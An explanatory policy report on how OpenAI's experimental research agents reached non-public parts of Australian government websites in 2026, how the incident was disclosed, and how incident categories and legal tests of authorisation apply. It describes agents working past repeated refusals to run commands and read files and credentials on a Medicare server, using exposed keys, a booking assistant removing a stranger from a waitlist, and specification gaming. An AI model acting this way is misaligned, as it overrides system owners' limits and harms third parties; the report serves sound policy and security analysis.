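# Should unauthorised access to government systems by AI agents be a new category of security incident?

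## AI agents, the parties involved and what a security incident is

An AI agent is an AI model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that carries out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. People use agents to write software, book appointments and gather information from websites. In June 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running agents on research tasks when they reached non-public parts of Australian government websites, though nobody had told them to break in. Computer security has long had rules for intruders and rules for accidents, but this kind of access fits neither set of rules well. In this report, "unintended agent access" means unauthorised access by an AI agent that no person instructed to obtain it. Governments now have to decide whether it needs its own category or fits an existing one.

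### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, engineers wrap it in a program, often called a harness, which carries out the actions that the model's text calls for and feeds back the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's agent for software work. The harness first assembles a prompt containing the user's task, some standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a description of the limits on their use. The model replies with either a final message to the user, which ends the loop, or a request for a tool call, such as running a command or searching the web. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One task can take hundreds of these rounds.

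Suppose the agent requests a web page and the server refuses. The refusal comes back as text, like any other tool result, and goes into the prompt beside the unfinished task. The loop has no built-in rule that a refusal ends the work. The model's next step depends on its training and instructions. It may report the refusal, look for the same facts elsewhere, or try another way to reach the same page. Users would usually welcome a search elsewhere, which takes the same persistence as trying another way to reach the page.

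Some limits on an agent are technical barriers, while others are only instructions in the prompt. Codex has a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections a program can reach, but Bolin notes that it covers only the command tool that Codex provides. Tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports on dozens of breaches and describes a common pattern in which people set the objective, and the agents improvised the means and kept looking for a way past any barrier they met. The same persistence is much of what makes agents useful. Axios gives the example of Anthropic's model Claude, which went through 650 failed ideas before it made a major advance on a 167-year-old mathematical problem.

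In a case from August 2026, an Australian man asked his AI assistant to get him into a sold-out gym class. The assistant found a flaw in the booking system and reserved classes months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it found that the system let one customer cancel another's place, and it removed a stranger from the list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, noted that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the assistant could not undo it.

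The Directorate filed the gym case under "specification gaming", which means meeting the literal wording of an objective through a shortcut that defeats its purpose. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives a clearer example, in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime turns off security updates because they require a restart. Vague instructions can cause similar problems without any shortcut, when the agent misunderstands what the user meant.

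The broader term, misalignment, means behaviour by an AI system that departs from what its developer or operator intended. The term has spread from research papers to official and corporate documents. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, is a voluntary scheme for disclosing such behaviour, and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations* is a public alert about it. Misalignment does not always cause harm, and an agent that follows its instructions exactly can still do a great deal of damage.

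Some critics object that talk of an AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the incident possible. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," one critic, Mitchell, told Scientific American, about cases in which companies had built agents to find software flaws and then placed them in lax test environments. The objection is fair for hacking tests. It is weaker where the task was ordinary research, although even there somebody chose the tools and the limits.

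### Five parties and what each controls

A housing charity wants a list of the grants that a state agency paid last year. It subscribes to a research assistant from a software start-up and types in its request. The start-up wrote the harness and picked the tools, but the model comes from a large AI company. A contractor built and maintains the agency's grants website.

Here the AI company is the model developer, the start-up is the agent provider, and the charity is the operator, which runs the agent and sets its task. The agency is the system owner and the contractor is the system vendor. If the agent gains access it should not have, each of them influenced that outcome in a different way. The charity wrote a one-sentence task and saw none of the agent's individual requests. The start-up decided whether the agent must ask before it acts. The AI company's training shaped how the model responds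 to a refusal. The agency chose what to put on an internet-facing site, and the contractor wrote the check meant to keep outsiders out of part of it.

One organisation often fills several of these roles. In the Australian case, OpenAI was both developer and operator. But the developer and the provider are increasingly separate organisations. OpenAI's Codex can run on other companies' models, as InfoQ noted in *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026). In an update on harnesses, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists products such as Microsoft's MDASH, which coordinates more than 100 specialised agents across several models to find security flaws. The Directorate judges that a good harness around a mid-range model can match the results of the best models, at least in security work. So an investigator who knows only the model's name can infer rather little about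 what an agent could do or who gave it that ability.

### Events, incidents, breaches and near misses

The broadest term in the security vocabulary is *event*. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets. A login attempt and an application's response to a request are both events, and most events are of no interest to anybody.

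A *vulnerability* is a weakness in a system that someone could use to get round its protections. It is a condition, not an event, and can exist in a website for years before anyone finds it.

A *security incident* is an event that harms or threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the data, integrity means that only they can change it, and availability means that they can access it when they need to. Governments define the term differently. The American definition, which Nelson and colleagues take from a 2014 statute, covers an occurrence that jeopardises any of the three "without lawful authority", and any violation of law, security policy or acceptable use policy. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Cyber security terminology* (2026) instead requires an unwanted or unexpected security event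 that has compromised business operations or is significantly likely to do so.

Neither wording requires malice. VITA's *Information Security Incident*, the glossary entry of Virginia's state IT agency, includes the phrase "whether intentional or accidental". Still, these documents were plainly written with an adversary in mind, since all seven examples of incidents that Nelson and colleagues give are things "an attacker" does.

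A *data breach* is an incident in which protected data reach someone with no right to them, and many privacy laws impose special duties when one occurs. The nearest term in the Australian Signals Directorate's glossary is "data spill", the accidental or deliberate exposure of data to people without a need to know, or to an "uncontrolled or unauthorised environment". A *near miss* is an event that could have compromised data or services but did not, either because a safeguard worked or because the harm did not occur. This is the sense of the European Union's legal definition, reproduced in *Near Miss*, a glossary page from the German research organisation Fraunhofer.

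The charity's agent opens the public list of grants and finds no amounts for one programme. It requests the page where agency staff enter the amounts, but the site blocks the request. It then tries an older section of the site, where the contractor forgot to install the same check, and opens a staff page containing an empty form. The same gap exposes the applicants' bank account numbers one link further on, but the agent never follows that link. It reports to the charity that the amounts are unavailable.

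Every request in this episode was an event, and the missing check was a vulnerability even before the agent was involved. If the agency had authorised only its own staff to open the page, opening it was a security incident under the American definition. That is doubtful under the Australian wording, because one look at an empty form compromised no business operations, and the agency would have to argue that the gap made some worse result significantly likely. No protected data left the site, so the episode was a near miss for the bank account numbers rather than a data breach.

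Small changes to the case would change how it is classified. If the agent had followed the last link, the agency would have a data breach, probably even if no human ever read the numbers, because a copy in the agent's records on the start-up's servers would seem to count as data in an uncontrolled environment. If the older page had also blocked the agent, the server log would show a few odd requests that probably nobody would investigate.

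### Five things "a new category" can mean

Somebody who asks for a new category of incident may want any of five quite different things.

The most modest kind of new category is a code in incident statistics, an extra option on the list staff use to record what happened. A code lets an agency count cases and see whether they are rising without someone reading through the written descriptions. It places no duty on anyone. Common lists already have some legal backing, since the European Union's NIS2 Directive on cyber security requires national response teams to promote shared classification schemes for handling incidents.

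A legal definition fixes the meaning of a term in a statute so that other provisions can refer to it, but it has no effect by itself. "Near miss" became a term of European law through such a definition, and national versions in German and Dutch followed.

A reporting trigger is the condition that starts a legal duty to notify someone. Adding a trigger to a category costs companies money, because they must watch for the condition and meet a deadline once it occurs. Every trigger needs a definition, but a type of incident can be defined without a reporting duty, or with a different one from other types. The NIS2 Directive, for instance, covers notifications of "significant" incidents in one article and those of near misses in another. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, produced by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C)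 after the OpenAI case, recommends that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting on AI safety, including reports of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". OpenAI's misalignment framework provides for some similar reporting, but it is voluntary and the company sets the terms.

A category can also be a response plan, which settles in advance who takes charge, whom they call and when the matter goes to ministers. The Department of Home Affairs' *Australian Cyber Response Plan* does this for cyber incidents in general. PM&C found that Australia's procedures worked well for malicious activity but were not designed to recognise an incident of the new kind. Because officials were unsure how novel the OpenAI case was, its wider implications did not get early attention across government.

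The last and most serious meaning is a criminal offence. An offence defines conduct that the state may punish, and for serious crimes it usually includes a fault element, which is the state of mind a prosecutor must prove, such as intention or recklessness. A statistical code can cover an episode in which nobody meant any harm, but it would be drastic to create an offence that did so.

Someone can consistently accept some of these five and reject others. For example, they might want a code and a reporting trigger, but think that the existing response plan needs only an extra page and the criminal law needs no change. Arguments about "the category" go wrong when people treat a reason for one of the five as a reason for another, so this report discusses them separately from here on.

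Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advises organisations to manage AI security within established cyber security frameworks, not as a separate discipline. A few months later, Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) found the established procedures inadequate and proposed that the government consider new reporting duties. The two positions conflict somewhat on response plans, because the guidance counts incident response among the established practices that organisations should extend to agents. They hardly conflict on reporting, because an organisation can run its agents under its existing security framework while the law requires the agents' developer to tell the government when one of them gains unauthorised access to a system.

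## What OpenAI's agents did on Australian government websites

### The task and the first attempts

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. The company gave the model detailed research questions on many subjects, like those users might ask, and expected it to answer from published statistics. One question was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. OpenAI gave this description of the task in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology it posted three months later, which Gibson (2026) quoted at length in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*.

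In June, the agents worked on the live internet, so a model that was stuck on a question about Victoria could send requests directly to Australian government servers. Smalley and Greig (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI has since blocked live access in these research environments and gives its models stored copies of web pages instead.

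According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on government emails and text messages, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the federal agency that compiles national health statistics. OpenAI's milder account is that its agents collected aggregate statistics, some of them through third-party browsing and download services, and directly queried the data behind the institute's charts. Separate attempts to get past access controls failed, and the material the agents downloaded appears to have been public.

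There is some outside evidence of such attempts. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, searched the public records of a website-scanning service and found agents probing the institute in May and June, along with an American university library and the statistics site Data USA. Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that these agents used well-known attack techniques during what Transluce called "mundane data retrieval tasks". Transluce linked them to groups of agents previously attributed to OpenAI, and an OpenAI spokesperson said much of the activity overlapped with cases the company was already investigating. Nobody has established whether any of these probes belonged to the same run as the question about skin medicines.

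### Inside the Medicare portal

Between about 4 and 5 am Canberra time on Friday 19 June, the agent turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. It was still late morning on 18 June in San Francisco, which is why some reports give the earlier date. The service belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. The public could use the portal to generate reports on Medicare services and medicine spending. NPR's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) described it as popular with researchers and academics, so it was a sensible place to look for the figure.

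Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said that the site had repeatedly blocked the agent's requests before the agent found a way around the blocks. OpenAI's first notice to the agency said the model had discovered that it could pass commands to the server that produced the portal's reports. It did this through the part of the portal where the public fills in a form to request a report, and the server would run the commands without requiring an account or password.

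With this access, the agent ran commands, obtained a list of files and read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings. It looked through technical information and source code and retrieved aggregate statistics. According to the notice, it also created a "small test file" on the server and read it back. Creating even a trivial file matters for classification because it changes the system, so the episode affected the server's integrity as well as the confidentiality of its contents.

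OpenAI says the agent did all of this to find the figure it was originally looking for. The company's review found no evidence that the agent read patient records, deleted data or gave itself lasting access to the server. The Australian government also said the agent had accessed no personal information.

### Three state agencies

OpenAI's agents also reached three state systems. The New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research offers a public Crime Mapping Tool, which gives each visitor's browser the credentials it needs to request data. A model researching public crime statistics sent requests through this tool. As well as crime statistics, the system returned operational jobs, logs and details of how the application was configured. OpenAI says the model did not access any individual's crime records.

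In Victoria, agents found an exposed access key, which programs use like a password. They used it to query the reporting system of the Victorian Agency for Health Information, which OpenAI lists under the state's Department of Health, and retrieved configuration details and aggregate survey results. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this should have been accessible, because that depends on the agency's access policies.

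The third state case became public on 2 October, after the apology. A model had queried the NSW National Parks and Wildlife Service's Fire History service in a way that OpenAI said "went beyond its intended use", and had gathered summary fire statistics that the service did not offer to the public. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the results it had reviewed contained no personal information. The NSW Premier's Department believed the access had happened in June and said OpenAI had told officials about it only the day before.

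The agents appear to have obtained similar material from each agency, mostly summary statistics and technical details, but their methods varied widely. They ran commands on the Medicare server, whereas they only asked a public crime map for more data than its designers expected people to request.

### How OpenAI discovered the access

OpenAI discovered what its agents had done through its own review, without an alert from any of the Australian agencies. The review began after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI then searched its earlier training and evaluation runs for other organisations that its agents had affected. The review covered "billions" of runs, and by 12 August the company's security team had recorded the Medicare incident internally.

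Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have AI models examine around 50 petabytes of data on about 7,000 dedicated processors. By early October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving misaligned agents. A company spokesperson had said in late September that the review would take months because staff had to verify each case. Staff were starting with the most serious incidents and working towards lesser ones, such as agents spamming websites. The number of organisations may therefore rise, and not all of the incidents are necessarily like the Medicare one.

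The review also shows that OpenAI was better placed than Services Australia to find such access, because it held the records of what its agents had tried and why. Services Australia had only its own servers' records of the exchange, and had noticed nothing in almost three months. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not written to the agency.

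### An email to a public inbox

OpenAI wrote to Services Australia at 2.42 am Canberra time on Thursday 10 September (mid-morning on 9 September in San Francisco). This was nearly 83 days after the access and at least 29 days after OpenAI had recorded the incident internally.

The email went to an address that the agency keeps for cyber security tip-offs from the public. It reported a "security vulnerability", outlined what the model had done, and offered the agency's security teams a briefing and supporting evidence. Staff found it during what the documents call a "daily sweep" of the inbox at 2.12 pm on Friday, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and began to assess it.

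After the weekend, on Monday 14 September, the cyber security team started checking whether the vulnerability was real. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, told other technology executives that his staff were investigating "a potential vulnerability". Work to repair and harden the system was already under way, and analysts in the agency's operations centre carried on overnight. On Tuesday the team confirmed the flaw with the help of penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

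Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate the same day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a digest of press reports that credits the Guardian for much of this part of the chronology. The digest found no explanation for the five days between the email's arrival and that call. Documents released since then largely explain the delay, which included a day and a half when the email sat unread, a weekend, and two days of testing.

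The email reported that the portal had a weakness and that an outside agent had already used it. The sequence of work at Services Australia suggests that staff responded mainly to the weakness. A technical team can test and repair a vulnerability largely on its own, but an intrusion also raises the questions of what the intruder took and who else in government needs to know. OpenAI sent the email to a tip-off address, which probably encouraged staff to treat it as a vulnerability report, although it said outright that the model had read internal files.

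The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on about 19 September, nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, twelve days after the company had offered a briefing. PM&C's Rapid Review attributed part of the slow response to uncertainty about whether the incident was novel. PM&C concluded that technical agencies and the Coordinator need to share information better.

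OpenAI told the agencies at different times. It wrote to the Victorian health department on 10 September as well, but to the NSW crime statistics bureau only on 18 September and to the Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. It told the national parks service on 1 October. The company said the institute's case had not met its threshold for disclosure, because the access "seemed consistent with public access".

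Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister at the time, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September. Marles said afterwards that Altman had not mentioned the incident.

### Publication, apology and the parliamentary hearing

Albanese made the Medicare breach public on 24 September, Canberra time (23 September in New York), just after speaking with Altman by telephone. Both were in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. Albanese said he had expressed "Australia's extreme concern", and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government and that the way it did so was unacceptable. The released documents show that government staff had worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to.

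In a brief first response, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the models had been looking up answers to questions about Australia during an internal evaluation and "took actions we did not intend". The spokesperson said the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Albanese announced a taskforce, and the matter went to parliament's joint select committee on AI. The government also began considering whether the access had broken Australian law.

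OpenAI gave a fuller account in its apology, which was dated 28 September and read in Australia on the 29th. The company accepted that it should have told the agencies in mid-August. It said it had waited so that it could finish investigating and give them a complete account, but now thought it should have shared preliminary findings and kept them up to date. It called the episode "a new kind of cyber incident". That may well be right, but OpenAI had an interest in describing it that way, because people forgive a new kind of incident more easily than a familiar one handled badly.

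OpenAI said that, besides blocking live internet access, it had expanded its monitoring, and that its current systems would have detected the Australian activity and alerted staff to review it urgently. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reported that the company would pay for improvements to cyber defences and set up a local response task force. The newspaper described the June incursion as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

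On 6 October Kwon appeared before the parliamentary committee in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reported that OpenAI conceded it had botched its handling of the incident. The committee's chair, the Labor MP Jo Briskey, called the Medicare breach "utterly unacceptable". Kwon said that the breach was "not super-sophisticated" and that the response "was not good enough". He concluded that "it is better to inform even with partial information", and to use enough channels to reach several parts of government.

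Kwon said that OpenAI had found no other security incidents involving Australian websites beyond those already public. He also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their sites, since people with worse intentions could use agents to do deliberately what OpenAI's agents had done by accident. Dave Orr, head of safeguards at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, told the same hearing that his company had checked whether its models had accessed Australian government systems without authorisation and had found no cases.

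PM&C later judged the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate, but called the company's engagement since then constructive. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported on 10 November that the government planned to create an AI safety regulator in response. On 23 November the Minister for Government Services, Katy Gallagher, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Most of what the public knows about what happened inside government that September comes from these pages.

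### Where the accounts disagree

The most serious conflict is about credentials (passwords, keys and other secrets that give access to a system). In the email of 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found "no evidence" that the model accessed any. But the passage of the apology that Gibson reproduces lists credentials among the things the model retrieved from the same service. iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* highlighted this detail and suggested it might explain the government's alarm.

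OpenAI may have learned more in the 18 days between the two statements. For instance, the credentials could have been in settings files that the model had partly read, as OpenAI had already admitted in the email, but this is a guess. The difference between the statements mattered in practice, though how much depends on the kind of credentials, because some give very little access. A system owner that learns of stolen credentials should replace them, in case somebody uses them to get back in or to reach other systems, and the email gave Services Australia no reason to do so. The difference also weakens OpenAI's explanation for the delay. The company had waited four weeks in order to give a full account, but that account was wrong on a point that a security team would want to know first.

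The accounts also differ on what the agent wrote. Albanese said that it had written data to a government database. The email mentions one small test file, and the apology refers to "files" without describing them. Martin suggested that the files might be chart images of a type that the portal had generated automatically since at least 2018 whenever a visitor asked for a chart. That could explain some of the files, but it does not fit the test file, which the agent created and read back.

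Security researchers have questioned whether the agent hacked anything. Martin found that archived code from the portal directed visitors to an entry point that required no login, so the agent may not have needed a workaround to get in. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wondered why an agent "reading a website" was getting so much attention. Both commented on or before 25 September, when neither OpenAI nor the government had explained the technique. An open entry point could explain how the agent reached the server, but the apology later described commands, credentials and source code, which goes well beyond reading a website.

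Reports also differ on whether private data was at stake. Smalley and Greig describe the portal as "containing private information", whereas NPR says that it hosted aggregate data. If the server held only totals, the agent could not have found a patient's record however far it went, but if personal records were within its reach, patients' privacy depended on the agent looking only for data on skin medicines. The claim that it read no personal records is based on OpenAI's review and the government's assurances, and no outside party has confirmed it.

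The number of incidents depends on the source and on what counts as an incident. OpenAI's apology covers four agencies, and the fire service makes five, which matches the "at least five" websites in Information Age's report of the hearing, but ABC News called the fire service the second agency. The five include the Institute of Health and Welfare, whose system OpenAI says was never compromised. OpenAI also says the downloads were public, but agents did try to get past the institute's controls, so it belongs in the count only if attempts are included.

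The remaining discrepancies are mostly about dates. An Associated Press story carried by NPR says Albanese dated the breach to 18 July, but the government documents, OpenAI and a later ABC News report on the regulator all put it in June, so July looks like a mistake. Bot Mutiny gives 84 days between the access and the notice, counting from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone, the gap is a little under 83 days.

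The agent's activity logs could settle several of these questions, because they should show each request the agent made, each refusal it received and each file it read or wrote. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had released them when Martin examined the case in September, and there is no sign that either has done so since. The documents Gallagher released in November are correspondence recording what officials and the company told one another about the agent's actions.

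## When an AI agent's access counts as unauthorised

OpenAI's written apology for the June episode said that its models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". Kwon's opening statement to the parliamentary committee, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes, instead said "in ways they were not directed to". The two phrases refer to different kinds of permission. An operator decides what its agent may do, but the system's owner decides who may use the system and how, so access is authorised only if the owner permits it.

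An agent can lack its operator's permission to access a system even when the system's owner allows it. Smalley and Greig report that over the summer OpenAI's agents copied publicly accessible data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission without permission from the people training them. OpenAI had reason to be concerned, but the Commission had already opened the data to everyone. Conversely, an agent can do what its operator asked and still break into somebody else's system. Chris Minns, the Premier of New South Wales, worried that agents may break through limits even when people have told them not to, according to *OpenAI模型又闯祸，澳政府机构再遭入侵* (2026) from the Chinese news site 观察者网. His worry is about whether operators can control their agents, which does not settle whether a system's owner had allowed the access.

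### Three tests of authorisation

Few system owners write down everything visitors may and may not do, so somebody has to infer the limits. There are three rival ways to infer them.

Under the *barrier test*, access is unauthorised if the visitor got past a technical barrier, such as a login page or a filter that blocks certain requests. Under the *rule test*, it is unauthorised if the visitor broke a rule the owner had stated in the terms of use, a notice on the page or a letter. Under the *consent test*, it is unauthorised if the owner would have refused permission if asked.

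Suppose a museum visitor enters the workshop where staff restore paintings. If she picked a lock, she is an intruder under all three tests. If she walked through an open door marked "staff only", she broke a rule but did not get past a barrier. If the door was open and had no sign, she is an intruder only under the consent test, and most people would blame the museum more than her.

The barrier test is the easiest to apply from server records, but it can excuse a visitor who exploits an owner's carelessness. The rule test lets owners turn ordinary behaviour into a violation by adding a line to terms that hardly anyone reads. The consent test is useful with agents because it covers methods that nobody foresaw, but it requires guessing the owner's wishes, and owners may describe those wishes differently after an embarrassing incident.

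### American courts and the shopping agent

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" but does not define the phrase. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a Georgia police sergeant who used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money, against his department's policy. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed into the database and his motive made no difference. The majority described a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, in which a person either can or cannot enter a system or a particular area of it. This comes close to the barrier test, but the Court left open in a footnote whether a contract or policy can also be a gate.

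The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied the idea of gates to public web pages in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022). hiQ, an analytics company, collected LinkedIn profiles that anyone could view, and continued after LinkedIn told it in a letter to stop. The judges thought the Act probably did not apply, because a page open to everyone has no gate. The trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. So a company can breach a contract by ignoring a stated rule without committing unauthorised access.

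Courts have given more weight to a website's stated rules when access requires a login. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), users had given a company their passwords so that it could act on their Facebook accounts. The Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could still withdraw permission, and that the company's access became unauthorised when it continued after a cease-and-desist letter. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied this approach to AI agents before Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI start-up, in November 2025.

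Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. The browser sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to do next. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's agents were not permitted in its store, and repeated this afterwards. It also objected that Comet did not label the Assistant's requests as coming from an agent, which would have let Amazon block them. In March 2026 the trial judge ordered a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that the judge found that Amazon had not authorised the access, even though customers had allowed it.

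In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), decided on 4 August, the Ninth Circuit vacated that injunction and sent the case back to the trial court, without deciding whether the Assistant had authorisation. The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On the facts before them, the customer was the person who accessed Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. EFF, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed this as a sensible technical reading of "access".

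The decision is of limited help to OpenAI, because in Australia OpenAI set the task and ran the agents itself, with no separate customer. The judges also left open whether a company could exercise enough control over an agent to gain entry through it, and they said they were not creating a legal regime for agents. The case therefore does not settle which of the three tests to use. It does offer a reason not to read the Act broadly, since Amazon's approach could have exposed ordinary shoppers to criminal liability for helping the Assistant. The judges noted that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service, which again leaves the enforcement of stated rules mainly to contract law.

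### Two definitions in the Australian Criminal Code

Australian law is clearer as written. Under the Criminal Code, access to data is unauthorised if the person who causes it is not entitled to cause it, which is close to the consent test. The Code separately uses a barrier test to define "restricted data", as data held in a computer and protected by an access control system associated with a function of that computer.

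The two differ slightly from the tests described above. Under the *Cybercrime Act 2001*, which put these definitions into the Code, a person acting under a warrant is entitled to the access even without the owner's consent. An ulterior purpose does not by itself make access unauthorised, so an Australian court might well have treated Van Buren's search as the Supreme Court did. A provision of the Migration Act on tampering with identifying information, reproduced by the legal database AustLII, similarly depends on whether the person was "not entitled" to cause the change.

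The definition that matters depends on the offence. The basic offence in section 478.1 covers unauthorised access to restricted data, so a prosecutor has to show that there was no entitlement to access the data and that an access control system restricted it. Section 477.2 covers unauthorised modification of data that impairs it, and the prosecutor doesn't have to show that there was an access control system. The Australian law firm Sparke Helmore highlighted these two sections after AI agents broke into other companies' systems in July, and expected intention to be difficult to prove when a model acts on its own.

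The Code's wording would also cover some trivial acts. Access includes copying data and running a program, and modification includes adding data. The small test file that OpenAI's agent created on the Medicare server was therefore a modification, whatever it contained. A person causes access if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it, so a court could ask whether somebody at OpenAI caused the agent's actions without first treating the agent as a person. The offences also apply to conduct abroad that has results in Australia.

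### The archived code of the Medicare portal

At first, it looked as though the barrier test might clear the agent in the Medicare case. Martin reported that Recorded Future News, the publisher of The Record, had examined old copies of the portal. The examination began with a reconstruction posted on social media, which suggested that the agent had found an entry point open to guests. The journalists checked this against code saved by the Internet Archive and found that the site had actively sent visitors there.

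The portal had required no login for more than ten years. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page but also switched on guest access, which signs in any visitor automatically without a password. A file that the site sent to every visitor's browser directed users of the statistics service to the guest entry point. The same file listed the server's internal folder structure, so some of the "internal file names" that had alarmed the government may already have been public.

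Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), a post on a technology blog, adds that a 2025 academic paper had printed a link using the guest route. Services Australia named journalists and the general public among the portal's intended users. If the agent had only followed this route and downloaded statistics, it would have used the site as intended. Ciaran Martin, the former British cyber security chief, said it was still unclear whether the episode was "a hack in the normal sense of the term". The Record went further, suggesting that Australia's taskforce and parliamentary inquiry might be responses to a misconfigured website.

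The archived code is good evidence about the server's entry point but weaker evidence about what the agent did, because it dates from April 2025, fourteen months before the access, and cannot show what the agent requested. Novaknown sensibly points out that a public entry point does not make every file on the server public.

OpenAI's later statements filled much of this gap. In an email to Services Australia, quoted by Information Age, OpenAI said that the model had needed no account or password to get in, which matches the archived code. But it also said that the model had read parts of internal program files, and its apology, reproduced by Gibson, describes "non-public access" during which the model ran commands and retrieved credentials. A company apologising for its own product has little reason to exaggerate these points, and Ciaran Martin's doubt does not fit this later account.

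The agent went beyond the portal's purpose, but whether it passed a barrier depends on how "barrier" is defined. On a narrow view, a barrier is an identity check, and this route had none. The portal's flaw was that it lacked something that should have stopped the commands. On a wider view, a barrier is any part of the software that limits what a visitor can make the computer do. The form let people choose a report but not run commands, so the agent got past the form's limits by sending input that the server should have rejected.

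The wider view is better. Most serious attacks exploit a missing or faulty check, so the narrow view would excuse a criminal gang that used the same flaw to steal patient records. An American appeals court rejected a similar excuse in 1991, in the case of Robert Morris, a student whose self-copying program had spread through the early internet. It found his access unauthorised partly because he had exploited flaws in public-facing programs to do things unrelated to the programs' intended function.

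Relying on a program's intended function takes away some of the barrier test's advantage over the consent test, because nobody can identify that function without asking what the program's owner wanted. This hardly matters in the Medicare case, since no agency offers strangers the ability to run commands on its server. It matters much more when an agent asks an ordinary public tool for slightly more than the tool normally shows.

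Under Australian law, the data are "restricted" only if an access control system protected them, and a guest sign-in may or may not qualify. If the portal gave guests limited rights and withheld its program files from them, there is a strong case that the data were restricted. If the software applied no limits to guests, a defence lawyer could argue that the files were merely hidden.

### Refusals as notice

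If refusals like those Albanese described at the Medicare site count as notice from the owner, an agent that works around them breaks a stated rule. The rule test would then apply even to a site with no terms of use.

Web servers answer failed requests with standard codes, only some of which concern permission, such as the codes for a forbidden page or a missing login. Others mean that a page does not exist, that the server is overloaded or that the visitor has sent too many requests. Some sites also block whole ranges of internet addresses to keep out automated traffic, even from pages that anyone could read at home. Such a block shows an agent that one request failed, but may not show whether the data are private.

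The Ninth Circuit noticed this problem in *Power Ventures*. Facebook had sent the company a letter and blocked its internet addresses, and the company had switched addresses. In a footnote, the judges doubted that getting round an address block would make access unauthorised without the letter, because a blocked visitor may never realise that the owner meant to keep them out. They relied on the letter, which people at the company had read.

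Nobody at OpenAI received a letter of that kind before or during the June access, because Services Australia had not noticed the agent. The refusals went into the agent's prompt, and OpenAI's security team did not record the episode until August. A company is often held responsible for what its employees learn at work, but it is unsettled whether it is also responsible for a message that only its software received. The Ninth Circuit found "little to no existing caselaw" on ascribing responsibility for agents.

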